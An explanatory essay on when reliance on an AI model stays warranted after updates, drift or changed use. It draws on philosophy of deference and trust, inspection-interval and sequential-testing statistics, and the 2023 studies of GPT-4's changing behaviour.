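# Renewing warranted trust in AI systems after updates, drift and changed circumstances

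## What makes trust in an AI system warranted, and how it goes stale

Re-validation of an AI system means testing it again, after people have come to depend on it, to see whether their reliance is still justified. This is needed because most reliance on AI rests on a track record, meaning the system's observed past performance, and conditions later change. Companies replace the software behind a familiar product name. Tax rules, diseases and the people asking the questions change too. Philosophers have argued for decades over the general question of when a person should defer to someone who knows better and when she should think for herself. Hospitals, software firms and regulators now face practical versions of that question.

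A self-employed electrician might spend a year asking an AI chat assistant bookkeeping questions, such as whether she can deduct a van repair, how to word an invoice and which receipts to keep. At the end of the year, her accountant checks her books and finds nothing to correct. Next year she will presumably ask the assistant more and check its answers less. What does the first year show about how far she can trust it?

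The record supports the fairly narrow claim that one particular assistant, as it ran during those months, gave good answers to the questions that an electrician without employees asks, under the tax rules then in force. If she had used the same window to ask about hiring an apprentice, she would have had no record to go on. The record is also only as good as the checking behind it. An accountant's review is decent evidence, but a year without letters from the tax office is much weaker evidence, since many bookkeeping errors never prompt a letter.

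### Trust and what causes it

In ordinary use, "warranted" means reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust uses the word about as broadly, to cover trust that is justified, well-grounded or plausible. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues give it a narrower, causal meaning in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020). They start with the idea of a contract, which is whatever a user expects the system to do, such as give correct answers about deductible expenses or treat people of different races alike. A system is trustworthy to a contract if it can keep that contract. A person trusts the system if she believes it can keep the contract and accepts the risk that it won't.

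A user's trust in an AI system is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. One can test this by imagining that the system becomes worse at fulfilling the contract while everything else stays the same. Warranted trust would then fall. Trust that didn't fall would have some other cause, such as an attractive interface. Firms with large budgets tend to build both good models and attractive interfaces, so the two often occur together, but a user whose trust comes from the interface would keep trusting the system even if the model were ruined.

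Jacovi and colleagues use the same idea to propose an experiment in which researchers measure how much people trust a system, make the system worse or better, and then measure their trust again. An ordinary software update makes the same kind of change for every customer at once, but trust is seldom measured before or after it.

A definition based on evidence is easier to apply. Warranted trust is reliance supported by good evidence that the system is reliable for this task, in these conditions, now. The evidence must be current because the system can change. Suppose the electrician's provider switches to a new model in January. Her confidence in February still comes from last year's answers, so it would be just as high if the new model were bad at tax, at least until the errors came to light. By the causal test, her trust is no longer warranted, even if the new model is excellent. Jacovi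 and colleagues accept the odd consequence that people can have unwarranted trust in a trustworthy model and never be betrayed. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) makes a similar distinction, in which trust can be appropriate without being warranted. If the new model is good, the electrician's trust is appropriate only by luck. A track record is stale when it was gathered under conditions that have since changed in a way that may matter, and people who rely on one are in the electrician's position without feeling any difference.

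This kind of trust rests on how a system has behaved, not on any inspection of how it reasons. *Formalizing Trust* compares it to patients' trust in a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. Such trust is trust in an evaluation. According to the paper, the evaluation has to assume that the cases were accurate and representative when collected, that the process producing them has changed little since, and that the measure of success captures what the user wanted. Shift over time aside, the paper rates cases from actual use as the most trustworthy evidence of general behaviour. The electrician's own year of use is therefore in one respect better evidence than any laboratory test set, but it may be out of date.

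### What can change

A language model's behaviour depends first on its weights, the large set of numbers that training produces. A model version is one release of a model, with its own weights. Many providers also offer a pinned version, a dated model name that software developers can request so that behaviour stays the same. People who use a chat app usually get whatever the provider currently runs. Behaviour also depends on the harness around the model, which includes its standing instructions, the software that handles its memory, and its default settings. A new standing instruction to keep answers short can cause the model to leave out a caveat the electrician needed, even though the weights haven't changed. Misconfigured serving hardware, the machines that run the model, can also alter the output of identical weights.

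In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) list further changes of this sort, including recalibration, revised data processing and redesigned interfaces, and point out that users can go on picturing the system as it was before any of them. (The title is their term for users' inability to understand why a new version answers the same input differently from the old one.) They also note that two copies of what looks like one system can behave differently at different sites, because local data or update schedules differ. A colleague's good experience at another site may therefore not show how a user's own copy behaves.

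Even when a system stays the same, the inputs it receives can change over time, and so can the way those inputs relate to the right answer. Engineers call this drift. For example, Parliament changes the tax deduction for vehicles, and the assistant keeps giving last year's rule. Pinning the system to one version doesn't prevent this problem and may make it worse. Ferrario and Hatherley reject a halt to all updates because a frozen system gradually becomes less suited to its changing environment.

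The user can also change. The electrician hires an apprentice and starts asking about payroll, where the assistant has no record with her. Her goals can shift too. If she plans to sell the business, she may want books that a buyer can read easily, whereas before she only wanted the lowest lawful tax bill. This kind of change is probably the easiest to miss. A provider can log its updates and a statistician can look for drift in the data, but often only the electrician knows that she has hired someone, and she has no particular reason to connect the hire with her software.

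### Raz on when to defer

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave an influential account of deference, which he called the service conception of authority, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). His main subject was the authority of governments and laws, but the account also applies to advisers because it depends on what deferring does for the person who defers. Many readers found it implausible, and he modified parts of it and defended the rest in *The Problem of Authority* (2006).

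It centres on the normal justification thesis, under which a person has good reason to accept someone's directives if she is likely to comply better with the reasons that already apply to her by following those directives than by judging for herself. The electrician's reasons include paying the right amount of tax and having her evenings free, but not the provider's wish to keep her as a customer.

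The pre-emption thesis adds that the directive then replaces her own weighing of the reasons. Himma's *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right* quotes Raz as writing that the decision is "meant to replace the reasons on which it depends". If the adviser has done the job properly, the directive already reflects those reasons, so adding them again would count them twice.

The electrician can get more answers right by replacing her judgment with the assistant's than by combining the two. In an invented example, the assistant gets 90 percent of yes-or-no questions right, the electrician alone gets 75 percent right, and their mistakes are independent. Over 1,000 questions they disagree on 300, and the assistant is right on 225 of those. If she always follows it, she gets 900 right. If she overrules it on 100 of the disagreements, choosing them no better than chance, she loses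 75 correct answers and gains 25, so she gets 850 right.

In *Preemptive Authority* (2021), Grundmann argues that a layperson should defer to an expert and set aside her own reasons within the expert's domain, because the expert has typically already considered whatever relevant evidence she has. He also describes a rival view, held by Jennifer Lackey among others, on which the layperson treats the expert's judgement as very heavy evidence and adds it to her own. This might work better than pure deference for someone who can tell which of her own judgements are solid.

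Heidi Hurd raised a different objection in *Challenging Authority* (1991). Raz had illustrated his idea with a person so exhausted that she declines a business deal because she does not trust her assessment of it. Hurd replied that tiredness is only evidence that the assessment may be wrong. It gives the person a reason to believe something about the deal, but no reason to set her other reasons aside. This is a serious objection to the authority of law, but it matters little for an AI assistant, because nobody need suppose that the assistant has a right to be obeyed. Its answers are advice, which gives reasons for belief under Hurd's classification. Her objection also does not change the arithmetic about overruling a better adviser.

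The normal justification thesis rests on a comparison, and either side can change. Grundmann likewise defines expertise as being more reliable than a particular person in a particular domain, using that domain's methods. An astrophysicist predicts the return of a comet far better than a layperson, but is no better at spotting it once it is visible in the night sky. Expertise also depends on the time. Ptolemy was an expert astronomer in antiquity, but with the evidence he had, he would not be one today. A pinned model can similarly stop being an expert even though the model itself hasn't changed.

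So a drop in accuracy does not by itself end the case for deferring to an assistant. An assistant that slips from 90 percent to 80 is still more accurate than an electrician who answers 75 percent of the same questions correctly. If an evening course raises her accuracy to 95 percent, she no longer has reason to defer on those questions, unless the time saved is worth the extra errors. Monitoring the assistant would not reveal that her accuracy had changed.

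If an update then lowers the assistant's accuracy to 60 percent, the electrician will get 600 correct answers in 1,000 by following it, where her own judgement would have given her 750. The two would disagree on 450 questions instead of 300, which is a strong signal, but she would see it only if she were still working out her own answers. This is a difficulty for Raz's account. Re-weighing every answer would take all the work that deferring was supposed to spare her, but if she never weighs any, she cannot know that the justification still holds. She does seem to need to know this, because on Raz's view, as Placani sets it out in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, people are justified in following an authority only if they can form reliable beliefs that it is legitimate. Placani criticises the whole account for resting on that condition. The electrician might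 work out her own answer to a sample of questions, though this would use up some of the time that deferring saves.

### Clear mistakes and great mistakes

In *The Morality of Freedom*, Raz offers an approach that requires less work, based on a distinction between clear mistakes and great ones. His example is a long addition of some thirty numbers. If exactly one of the numbers has a decimal fraction and the total is a whole number, the total is clearly wrong, even though it may be off by very little. A total may also be off by thousands without any obvious sign, so that only someone who goes through the sum step by step will find the mistake. A person can therefore refuse to follow clear mistakes without redoing the reasoning, and keep most of the benefits of deference. Raz did not commit himself on whether clear mistakes really limit authority in this way, but he argued that authority could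 have this limit and still be useful.

The electrician can do some of this. She can tell that a deduction larger than the receipt is wrong without knowing any tax law. Grundmann discusses a similar case, in which five friends split a bill of 242 euros and one of them announces that each owes 450. The others can reject that figure without doing the division. In Grundmann's terms, an expert's word displaces only the layperson's reasons from within the domain, so the layperson can still use general knowledge from outside it to catch absurdities.

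This is less help once something has changed, because the errors that change produces are often great without being clear. Drift is close to the worst case. Last year's deduction looks sensible, is in the right format, and used to be correct. Payroll advice that suits a firm of fifty but not a firm of two is similarly hard to recognise as wrong. Whether an error is clear also depends on the person. Grundmann defines an outrageous judgement as one that gives a particular person, at a particular time, a strong impression of falsity, and the people with most reason to defer on a subject will tend to have the fewest such impressions about it.

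The impressions can also mislead in the other direction, by making a correct answer seem wrong. If a rope wrapped tightly round the equator is lengthened by 12 metres, it will stand about 1.9 metres off the ground all the way round, but most people guess close to zero. An improved version of the assistant may well seem wrong to the electrician when it corrects a mistake that the old version had made for a year and the electrician had come to believe.

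The absence of clear mistakes is not very reassuring either. Suppose that after an update 30 percent of answers are wrong, and one wrong answer in ten is clearly wrong. The chance of seeing no clear mistake in twenty answers is then about 54 percent. Raz used the distinction to say which directives a person might decline to follow. For someone relying on a machine, a clear mistake is more useful as a warning sign and a good reason to check the answers that looked fine. This makes it a trigger, an event that calls for re-validation regardless of the schedule.

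### Trust as not questioning

All of this assumes that the electrician is still checking. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a common form of trust in which people have stopped. To trust something to do its job is "to have an attitude of not questioning" that it will. This involves a disposition to accept what the thing delivers and a further disposition to turn aside questions about accepting it. Nguyen's main example is a climbing rope. A novice tests it gingerly and keeps telling herself that it will hold, while an experienced climber gives it no thought and can concentrate on the climb. Nguyen regards this attitude as necessary, because people with limited attention have to settle some matters this way, but also dangerous, because it saves effort by removing checks.

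Nguyen's account conflicts somewhat with that of Jacovi and colleagues, who hold that trust requires a person to perceive a risk. Nguyen's experienced climber has put the risk out of mind. Perhaps Jacovi and colleagues are describing the decision to rely on something, and Nguyen the reliance that follows.

Nguyen's most helpful point for checking is that a person can question a faculty in general while accepting what it tells her in particular cases. His example is a memory researcher who spends her working day on the failings of human memory, her own included, but still acts without hesitation on what she remembers about breakfast or a doctor's appointment. The electrician could likewise examine the assistant now and then and accept its answers in between. This eases the bind in Raz's account considerably, because she re-weighs the adviser and can still let its individual answers pre-empt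 her own judgment. Climbers do something similar when they ask whether to keep trusting an old rope. They want to know what has happened to that particular rope, because the maker's intentions don't settle the question.

Trust of this kind also resists evidence. On Nguyen's account, dislodging it takes considerably more than it would take to make an open-minded person doubt. One odd answer about a van will not be enough, just as one uneven paving stone does not make anyone distrust the pavement. So it would be unwise to rely on satisfied users to notice a change, especially the most satisfied ones.

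A rope remains the same rope as it wears, which gives it an advantage over software. Nguyen observes that the basic workings of Google Search might change without our knowing, which would also change the part of our thinking that we had handed over to it. If trusting a system doesn't lead us to ask whether that trust is still warranted, we need an outside prompt, such as a date in the calendar, a provider's notice of a new model or, for the electrician, the apprentice's first day.

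## Calculating how often to check

Anyone who schedules checks of an AI system has to decide how far apart to space them. Around 1960, engineers worked on this problem for equipment that can fail unnoticed. A missile in storage or a hospital's standby generator looks the same whether or not it works, so the owner finds out only by testing it or needing it. Kamins (1960), in *Determining Checkout Intervals for Systems Subject to Random Failures*, looked for the time between tests that gave the most readiness for the money, and Barlow, Hunter and Proschan published a more general solution in 1963. An AI assistant whose wrong answers look like right ones poses much the same problem.

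### The simplest model

Suppose harmful changes, such as a worse model or a new tax rule the assistant doesn't know about, affect the electrician's AI assistant at random, at an average rate of r per year. Each change costs the electrician L dollars per year from the day it happens until she finds it. A check costs c dollars, and she checks every T years.

She makes 1/T checks a year, so checking costs c/T a year. A change is as likely to come early in the interval between two checks as late, so on average it goes unnoticed for half the interval and costs LT/2. With r changes a year, the expected loss is rLT/2. Altogether:

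yearly cost = c/T + rLT/2

The first term falls as checks become rarer, and the second rises. The total is lowest where its slope is zero, which means −c/T² + rL/2 = 0. Solving for T gives:

best interval = √(2c/(rL))

At that interval the two terms are equal, and the yearly cost is √(2rLc). A textbook chapter, *Inspection Policies*, derives the same square root and notes that it has the same form as a classic formula for how often to reorder stock.

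The derivation assumes that a check takes no time and always finds any fault, that the electrician fixes the fault at once, and that changes occur at a constant rate. It also assumes that rT is small, so a second change rarely occurs before she has found the first.

In an invented example, a harmful change comes once in five years on average (r = 0.2) and costs $50 a day, and a check costs $200, perhaps for an hour or two of her accountant's time. The best interval is about 121 days and the yearly cost about $1,210. Here rT is only 0.07, and the exact condition in *Inspection Policies* shortens the interval by about a day. Other intervals cost more:

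| Days between checks | Checks, per year | Undetected faults, per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | $2,433 | $150 | $2,583 |
| 60 | $1,217 | $300 | $1,517 |
| 121 | $603 | $605 | $1,208 |
| 242 | $302 | $1,210 | $1,512 |
| 365 | $200 | $1,825 | $2,025 |

She has to guess at r and L, but doubling or halving the best interval adds only about 25 percent to the cost. Because of the square root, she would have to misjudge L by a factor of four to get the interval wrong by a factor of two.

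If she can run the check herself for $2, the best interval falls to about 12 days and the yearly cost to about $121. When a check costs a hundredth as much, she should run it ten times as often, and the total yearly cost falls to a tenth.

### The price of deferring

The yearly cost of deferring to the assistant includes both the checks and the losses that occur between them, and in Raz's comparison it counts against the adviser. If a working assistant is worth A dollars a year more to the electrician than her next-best option, such as a bookkeeper or her own judgement, relying on it pays only if A is greater than √(2rLc). An assistant that saves her $1,000 a year isn't worth using if each check costs $200, because checks and undetected faults together would cost $1,210 a year. If each check costs $2, she would be about $880 a year ahead.

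L should include only the losses she could avoid by finding the fault. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, similarly prove that an evaluation has no value to a company if the company's repairs can't respond to what it finds. If an electrician would keep using the assistant whatever the check showed, she should save her $200. The same is true if the assistant has become less accurate but is still better than anything she could switch to.

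### Relaxing the assumptions

Real checks miss some faults. Suppose each check finds an existing fault half the time, independently of earlier checks. A fault then lasts, on average, half an interval until the first check and one more interval after that, or 1.5T instead of 0.5T. The best interval for the $200 check falls to about 70 days, and the yearly cost rises to about $2,090. The independence assumption matters a great deal because a test without payroll questions will miss a payroll fault every time, and running it more often only adds cost. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* gives exact schedules for checks that can miss faults, and *A Criterion for the Economic Application of Imperfect Inspections* gives a rule for whether such checks are worth making.

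False alarms, by contrast, lengthen the best interval. If one check in twenty wrongly flags a healthy assistant, and each false alarm wastes $1,000 on investigation and switching, then each check costs on average $50 more than its price. For the $200 check, this lengthens the best interval to about 135 days. The effect is much larger for the $2 check, which now costs $52. Its best interval rises from 12 days to about 62, and the yearly cost from $121 to about $616.

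Harmful changes may also come in clusters, especially after updates. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* lets the frequency of checks vary over time. Under the resulting rule, set out in *Inspection Policies*, the frequency should be proportional to the square root of the current failure rate. If harmful changes are nine times as likely in the month after an update as in other months, checks should be three times as frequent that month.

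If the provider announces its updates, the electrician can save money by moving her checks to those dates. Suppose that four evenly spaced updates a year account for 80 percent of the risk. Checking right after each one costs $800 a year, and the remaining undetected faults cost about $90, so she pays about $890 instead of $1,210. But this works only for announced changes. Zhang and Esposito studied an AI agent that interviews job applicants by video, using 2,611 interviews that human reviewers had scored. The agent's largest change in quality, an improvement, came about seven weeks after the company's last recorded update, and nothing in the change log explained it. A decline could presumably go unrecorded in the same way, so it seems wise to keep some regular checks as well.

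*Inspection Procedures when Failure Symptoms Are Delayed* analyses faults that eventually become obvious without any check. If every fault in the example became obvious after a fixed delay, scheduled checks would be worth making only if that delay were longer than the best interval between checks, 121 days. The electrician would notice clear mistakes long before then, but she might not notice an outdated deduction until the tax office wrote to her.

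Some harms are too serious to weigh against the cost of checking. For a standby generator, *Inspection Policies* instead recommends the longest interval between checks that keeps the probability of it being dead in a power cut below a fixed limit. In the simple model, a system is faulty for a fraction rT/2 of the time, or 3.3 percent with checks every 121 days. Someone who will accept only 0.1 percent must check every three or four days, whatever the checks cost. If she can't, she shouldn't rely on the system for that task.

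### Why checks cost what they do

Small drops in accuracy are hard to tell from luck. Suppose someone wants to know whether an update has lowered an assistant's accuracy from 90 percent to 85. She accepts a 5 percent chance of seeing a difference, in either direction, when there is none, and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the real drop. If she tests the two versions on separate questions, the standard formula for the number of questions per version is:

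n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.05² ≈ 680

The 1.96 and 0.84 come from the two error rates, the middle bracket measures how much the results vary by chance, and 0.05 is the size of the drop. Because the drop is squared, smaller drops take many more questions to detect. Detecting a fall from 90 percent to 89 takes about 14,700 questions per version. Someone also has to mark the answers, and marking 680 at a minute each takes more than eleven hours.

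Short, frequent checks of twenty questions are a good defence against large drops in accuracy but nearly useless against small ones. Suppose the electrician treats six or more wrong answers as an alarm. An assistant with 90 percent accuracy will set it off about 1 percent of the time. One that has fallen to 60 percent will set it off about 87 percent of the time, but one that has fallen to 85 percent will do so only about 7 percent of the time.

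It helps to give both versions the same questions. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, compare the results question by question, using a test that Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947. The only evidence about which version is better comes from negative flips, which are questions that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, and from flips in the other direction. If the versions are equally accurate, each flip is equally likely to go either way, so a large excess of negative flips shows that the new version is worse.

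How much this saves depends on how many answers flip. If accuracy drops from 90 percent to 85 because 7 percent of answers become wrong and 2 percent become right, about 280 questions are enough. If 12.5 percent become wrong and 7.5 percent become right, the test needs about 625, hardly fewer than with separate questions. Kübler and colleagues mostly tested compressed copies of a model, which tend to give the same answers as the original. They could detect a drop of 0.3 percentage points with about 20,000 questions. A completely new model will probably flip more answers, so the saving will be smaller.

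Some results flip even when the model itself has not changed. When Kübler and colleagues reran the same model, or ran it on different hardware or software, 1.3 to 2.8 percent of the results flipped because of tiny rounding differences. A few flipped results are therefore no cause for alarm.

They also shortened a test of 12,032 questions by almost half. They ran the original model ten times with a little randomness and dropped the 5,604 questions whose results never varied. When they tested two compressed versions of the model, the remaining questions still produced more than 85 percent of the flips. *Multi-LLM Orchestration for High-Quality Code Generation* (2025) proposes a riskier shortcut, which is to test a new version only on the problems that the old one failed. This cuts the text the model must generate by 83 percent, but it can't find any negative flips, which matter most to someone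 who already relies on the system. The paper also proposes a full test once a year to look for them.

### Watching results as they arrive

Marked results often arrive a few at a time, such as an accountant's verdict on a few answers each week, rather than from a single large test. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed a way to add up such evidence, the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM. Suppose an assistant normally gets 10 percent of answers wrong and its user wants to know if this rises to 20 percent. She keeps a running score, adding 0.85 for each wrong answer and subtracting 0.15 for each right one, but never letting it go below zero. At 10 percent errors the score would fall by 0.05 per answer on average, so it stays near zero. At 20 percent it rises by 0.05 per answer on average, and an alarm set at 4 will typically sound in under a hundred answers.

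A higher alarm level means fewer false alarms but slower detection. *KAISEN* (2026) reports a trial of CUSUM charts on medical risk models for 16 diseases, with an artificial shift in each of 48 runs. Raising the alarm level from four standard deviations to eight reduced runs with false alarms from 11 to 3, but it also reduced detections from 41 to 38 and roughly doubled the average delay.

*Anytime Validity is Free* (2025) explains that an ordinary significance test keeps its nominal error rate only if the analyst waits for all the planned observations before looking. Each time the analyst reruns the test on new results, there is another chance of a false alarm. In *Who Drifted* (2026), Li monitored an AI judge, a model that grades another model's answers, by comparing its grades with fixed human ones. When Li repeated a test with a nominal error rate of 5 percent after every observation,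 it raised a false alarm in 75 percent of the runs in which the judge had not changed.

Anytime-valid tests solve this problem. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) defines them as tests whose chance of ever raising a false alarm stays within a chosen limit, even with endless data. One way to build such a test is to imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the results have got worse, at odds that would be fair if nothing had changed. If nothing has changed, she has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, however long she plays, so an alarm set at $20 has at most a 5 percent chance of ever being raised falsely. If the results have got worse, a sensible betting strategy tends to make her richer. Li's test of this kind raised false alarms in 3 percent of the unchanged runs.

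This protection can make real changes harder to detect. *WATCH* (2025) traces the best-known sequential test to Abraham Wald in 1945. According to *Anytime Validity is Free*, that test is usually much less likely to detect a real change by the planned sample size than the best ordinary test. A company that wants one verdict on one update might as well fix the number of questions in advance and wait for all the results.

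The risk of error also builds up over repeated updates. If a company tests twenty updates and each test has a 5 percent chance of a wrong verdict, the chance of at least one wrong verdict is about 64 percent. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) describes today's practice as checking each version on a stored benchmark at a fixed confidence level. One alternative it considers is spreading a single error budget over all the updates.

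### Cheap alarms and costly tests

A cheap, unreliable alarm can show when an expensive test is worth running. *Machine Monitoring Using Probability Thresholds and System Operating Characteristics* (Pollock and Alden, 1995) gives a rule for doing this with factory machines. Signals such as sensor readings give only a rough idea of a machine's condition, and the operator has to stop production to learn it for certain. After each signal, the operator updates the probability that the machine has failed, and stops to check once this probability reaches a threshold.

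In the running example, the probability of a fault 60 days after the last check is about 3.3 percent. Suppose a cheap alarm sounds for 80 percent of faulty assistants and 5 percent of healthy ones. If it sounds, the odds of a fault increase sixteenfold and the probability rises to about 35 percent. With another 60 days until the next scheduled check, the expected loss from waiting is about $1,050, so the $200 test is clearly worthwhile. Without the alarm, the expected loss is only about $100.

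The electrician could also replace her scheduled $200 tests with this alarm. If the alarm costs $2 to run and its misses are independent, she should run it about every 24 days and pay for the full test only when it sounds. The total, including the tests that confirm real faults, comes to about $400 a year instead of $1,210.

*RADE* (2026) proposes counting how often two versions of a system handle the same request differently, for example when one answers it and the other passes it to a person. This count could serve as a low-effort alarm because it needs no marking. A difference is not necessarily a fault, but it identifies a request that someone should look at. The count would miss a wrong deduction that replaced a right one, because both versions would have given an answer. It could also react to harmless changes, and *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) argues that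 these should not trigger burdensome intervention. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) avoids this problem by looking for an excessive rise in a model's average error and ignoring input changes that do not cause one.

Li used a cheap AI judge on every answer and an expensive one on a sample. This detected drops in quality at about a third of the cost of using the expensive judge throughout. But the monitor had to keep separate scores for each topic, because when it pooled them, it never detected a mild drop in only one. An average over all the electrician's bookkeeping questions could hide a payroll fault in the same way.

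The grader, whether human or AI, can also change. Zhang and Esposito found that two human reviewers who scored the same batches of interviews differed by 0.79 standard deviations. When the stricter one joined partway through, the raw scores stayed flat even though the agent was improving. To detect changes in an AI judge, Li had it repeatedly regrade 200 fixed answers that people had already marked. Since the answers never change, any lasting shift in their grades must come from the judge. This caught a real switch to another judge model in all 60 runs on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on another. Including the regrading, the whole scheme cost about 64 percent as much as using the expensive judge on everything.

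*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes using CUSUM charts to track how often clinicians disagree with an AI judge. It also recommends a review after any report of serious harm or the return of a known failure, whatever the chart shows.

### Research on when to retrain or re-test

Retraining a model usually costs far more than testing it, but deciding when to do each is a similar problem. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods for timing retraining. On a dataset of electricity prices, the best schedule in hindsight never retrained the model when retraining was expensive, and retrained it 5.6 times on average when retraining was cheap. A standard drift alarm triggered retraining once on average in both cases, because it ignored cost. The paper's own method forecasts how accurate the old and retrained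 models will be and compares the total costs. It had the lowest combined cost of errors and retraining on six of seven datasets, and came second on the other.

Katz (2026), in *When Should Forecasting Models Be Re-Specified?*, states the general rule that a model should be changed when the expected loss avoided exceeds the cost of the change. A fixed schedule is the special case in which evidence against every model builds up at the same steady rate. On 47,982 monthly data series, a fixed schedule that needed little computation captured almost all the available accuracy. A simple error monitor did no better than a fixed schedule with the same number of model searches. A more elaborate detector beat its matching schedule at all five forecast horizons, but only when a conservative rule then chose the new model. The choice of model made little difference on these series, so no method could gain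 much. More sophisticated timing might be worth more for AI services, where a single update can do a lot of harm.

Zhang and Esposito derive the same square-root formula for an agent whose quality drifts gradually, replacing the rate of harmful changes with the speed of drift. They could not calculate the best interval because they didn't know what evaluation or failure cost the interviewing company, so they estimated how quickly an evaluation goes out of date. After about five weeks without a new evaluation, the uncertainty about the agent's quality was as large as the biggest change they had seen around any of the company's updates. The estimate is rough (the range is 1 to 21 weeks) because they had only 14 batches of scores and most of the movement came in a few sudden jumps. The company was evaluating the agent about every two weeks, often enough to detect a change of that size.

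## GPT-4 in 2023 and the outside monitoring of AI services since

By the early summer of 2023, many regular users of ChatGPT believed that GPT-4, the strongest model it then offered, had got worse since its release in March. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, denied degrading it. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren’t convinced*, thought people were probably just noticing more flaws as the novelty wore off. The measurements that turned these impressions into a public argument came in July from Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*

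### The March and June versions of GPT-4

The three researchers put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and of GPT-3.5, an older and cheaper model. In one test, they asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4 got 97.6 percent right in March and 2.4 percent in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. In another, they used 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a website that tests programmers' solutions. LeetCode accepted 52 percent of GPT-4's unedited answers from March and 10 percent of those from June.

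Two Princeton researchers, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), found faults in both tests in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*. All 500 numbers in the primality test were prime, so a model that always answered yes would have got full marks. They tried 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes above 30. The March version of GPT-4 called nearly all of these prime too, while the June version called nearly everything composite. They thought that neither version was checking for factors, and that the model's usual guess had changed from prime to composite. In the coding test, the June version had put formatting marks around its code, probably so that it would display neatly in a chat window. LeetCode can't run code with those marks, and nobody had checked whether the code between them was correct.

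Narayanan and Kapoor also argued more broadly that a model can keep a capability but stop displaying it. A model gets its capabilities from a long and expensive first stage of training, which its maker never repeats. Its behaviour depends heavily on fine-tuning, a cheaper later stage that companies redo regularly. So one should expect behaviour to change far more than capability, and nothing in the study contradicted this. But Narayanan and Kapoor did not dismiss the complaints. A user may have spent weeks finding a way of asking that works, and if it stops working, it's little comfort that another would.

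Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers to the primes in a revised version of the study, which the *Harvard Data Science Review* published in 2024. On the mixed set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 percent to 51.1 percent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 percent to 76.2 percent. The June version of GPT-4 classified 98.7 percent of the numbers as composite.

The 84 percent is weaker evidence against guessing than it seems, because it depends on which composites were tested. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from those between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two-thirds of these are even or end in 5. A rule that called those numbers composite and everything else prime would also score about 84 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded such easy cases. This doesn't prove that the March version relied on last digits. Chen and colleagues read eight of its answers and judged the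 logic mostly sound, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor looked at a published example and saw that it listed possible divisors and then gave a conclusion without doing any division.

GPT-4's response to an instruction to think step by step certainly changed. In March it wrote 638 characters on average, and the instruction raised its score from 59.6 percent to 84.0 percent. In June it did not follow the instruction and wrote about four characters, and its score did not improve.

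The revision also dealt with the formatting marks. Once the researchers had removed them, GPT-4's score on the code test went up between March and June, from 52 percent to 70. Its scores on all eight tasks, with the marks left in, were:

| Task | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Telling primes from composites (1,000 numbers) | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting "happy numbers" in a range (500 questions) | 83.6% | 35.2% |
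| Sensitive questions answered directly (100) | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Opinion-poll questions answered (1,506) | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Multi-step factual questions, inside a search program | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| Code accepted as written (50 problems) | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| US medical licensing questions | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Visual puzzles (467) | about 25% | 27.4% |

(A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1.)

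Only some of these changes are losses. OpenAI presumably wanted GPT-4 to answer fewer sensitive questions. The jump on multi-step questions came at least partly from formatting, since the search program could not read March answers that broke its layout rules, even when they were right. On the medical questions, 12.2 percent of the answers changed, while accuracy had a net fall of 4.2 points. Between 4 and 8 percent of all the medical answers must therefore have gone from right to wrong.

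The smallest change, a capital letter, may have been the most damaging to software. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 to answer yes or no inside square brackets. It complied 99.5 percent of the time in March and 0.5 percent in June, because it had begun to capitalise the first letter. A person would hardly notice, but a program looking for the exact lower-case word would have failed almost every time.

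The study compared two dated versions that OpenAI offered side by side, so it can't show that either changed after its release. A developer who had pinned the March version could still use it in June, and its track record still applied. For people who requested a model by its general name, the record stopped applying when OpenAI switched that name to a newer version, as it did from time to time. Pinning helped only temporarily, because OpenAI kept each dated version for just a few months. Willison complained about disclosure, writing that "the lack of release notes and transparency may be the biggest story here."

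### Prompts that stop working after an update

These changes affect developers through their prompts, the fixed instructions that a program sends with each user's text. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, wrote four prompts for detecting toxic comments and ran them on five OpenAI models released over 18 months, using 1,000 online comments and 174 discussions from GitHub, a code-sharing site. They treated every pair of models as a possible update and found that accuracy fell in 58.8 percent of cases, usually by more than five percent.

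One of these was a silent update, a change to a deployed system that its users are not told about. In 2023 OpenAI moved the general name gpt-3.5-turbo from a March version to a June one. On the online comments, accuracy with a bare instruction fell from 76.7 percent to 67.1 percent, while accuracy with the same instruction and two worked examples rose from 73.3 percent to 77.4 percent. A developer who tested both prompts in the spring and chose the more accurate one would therefore have had the less accurate one by the summer.

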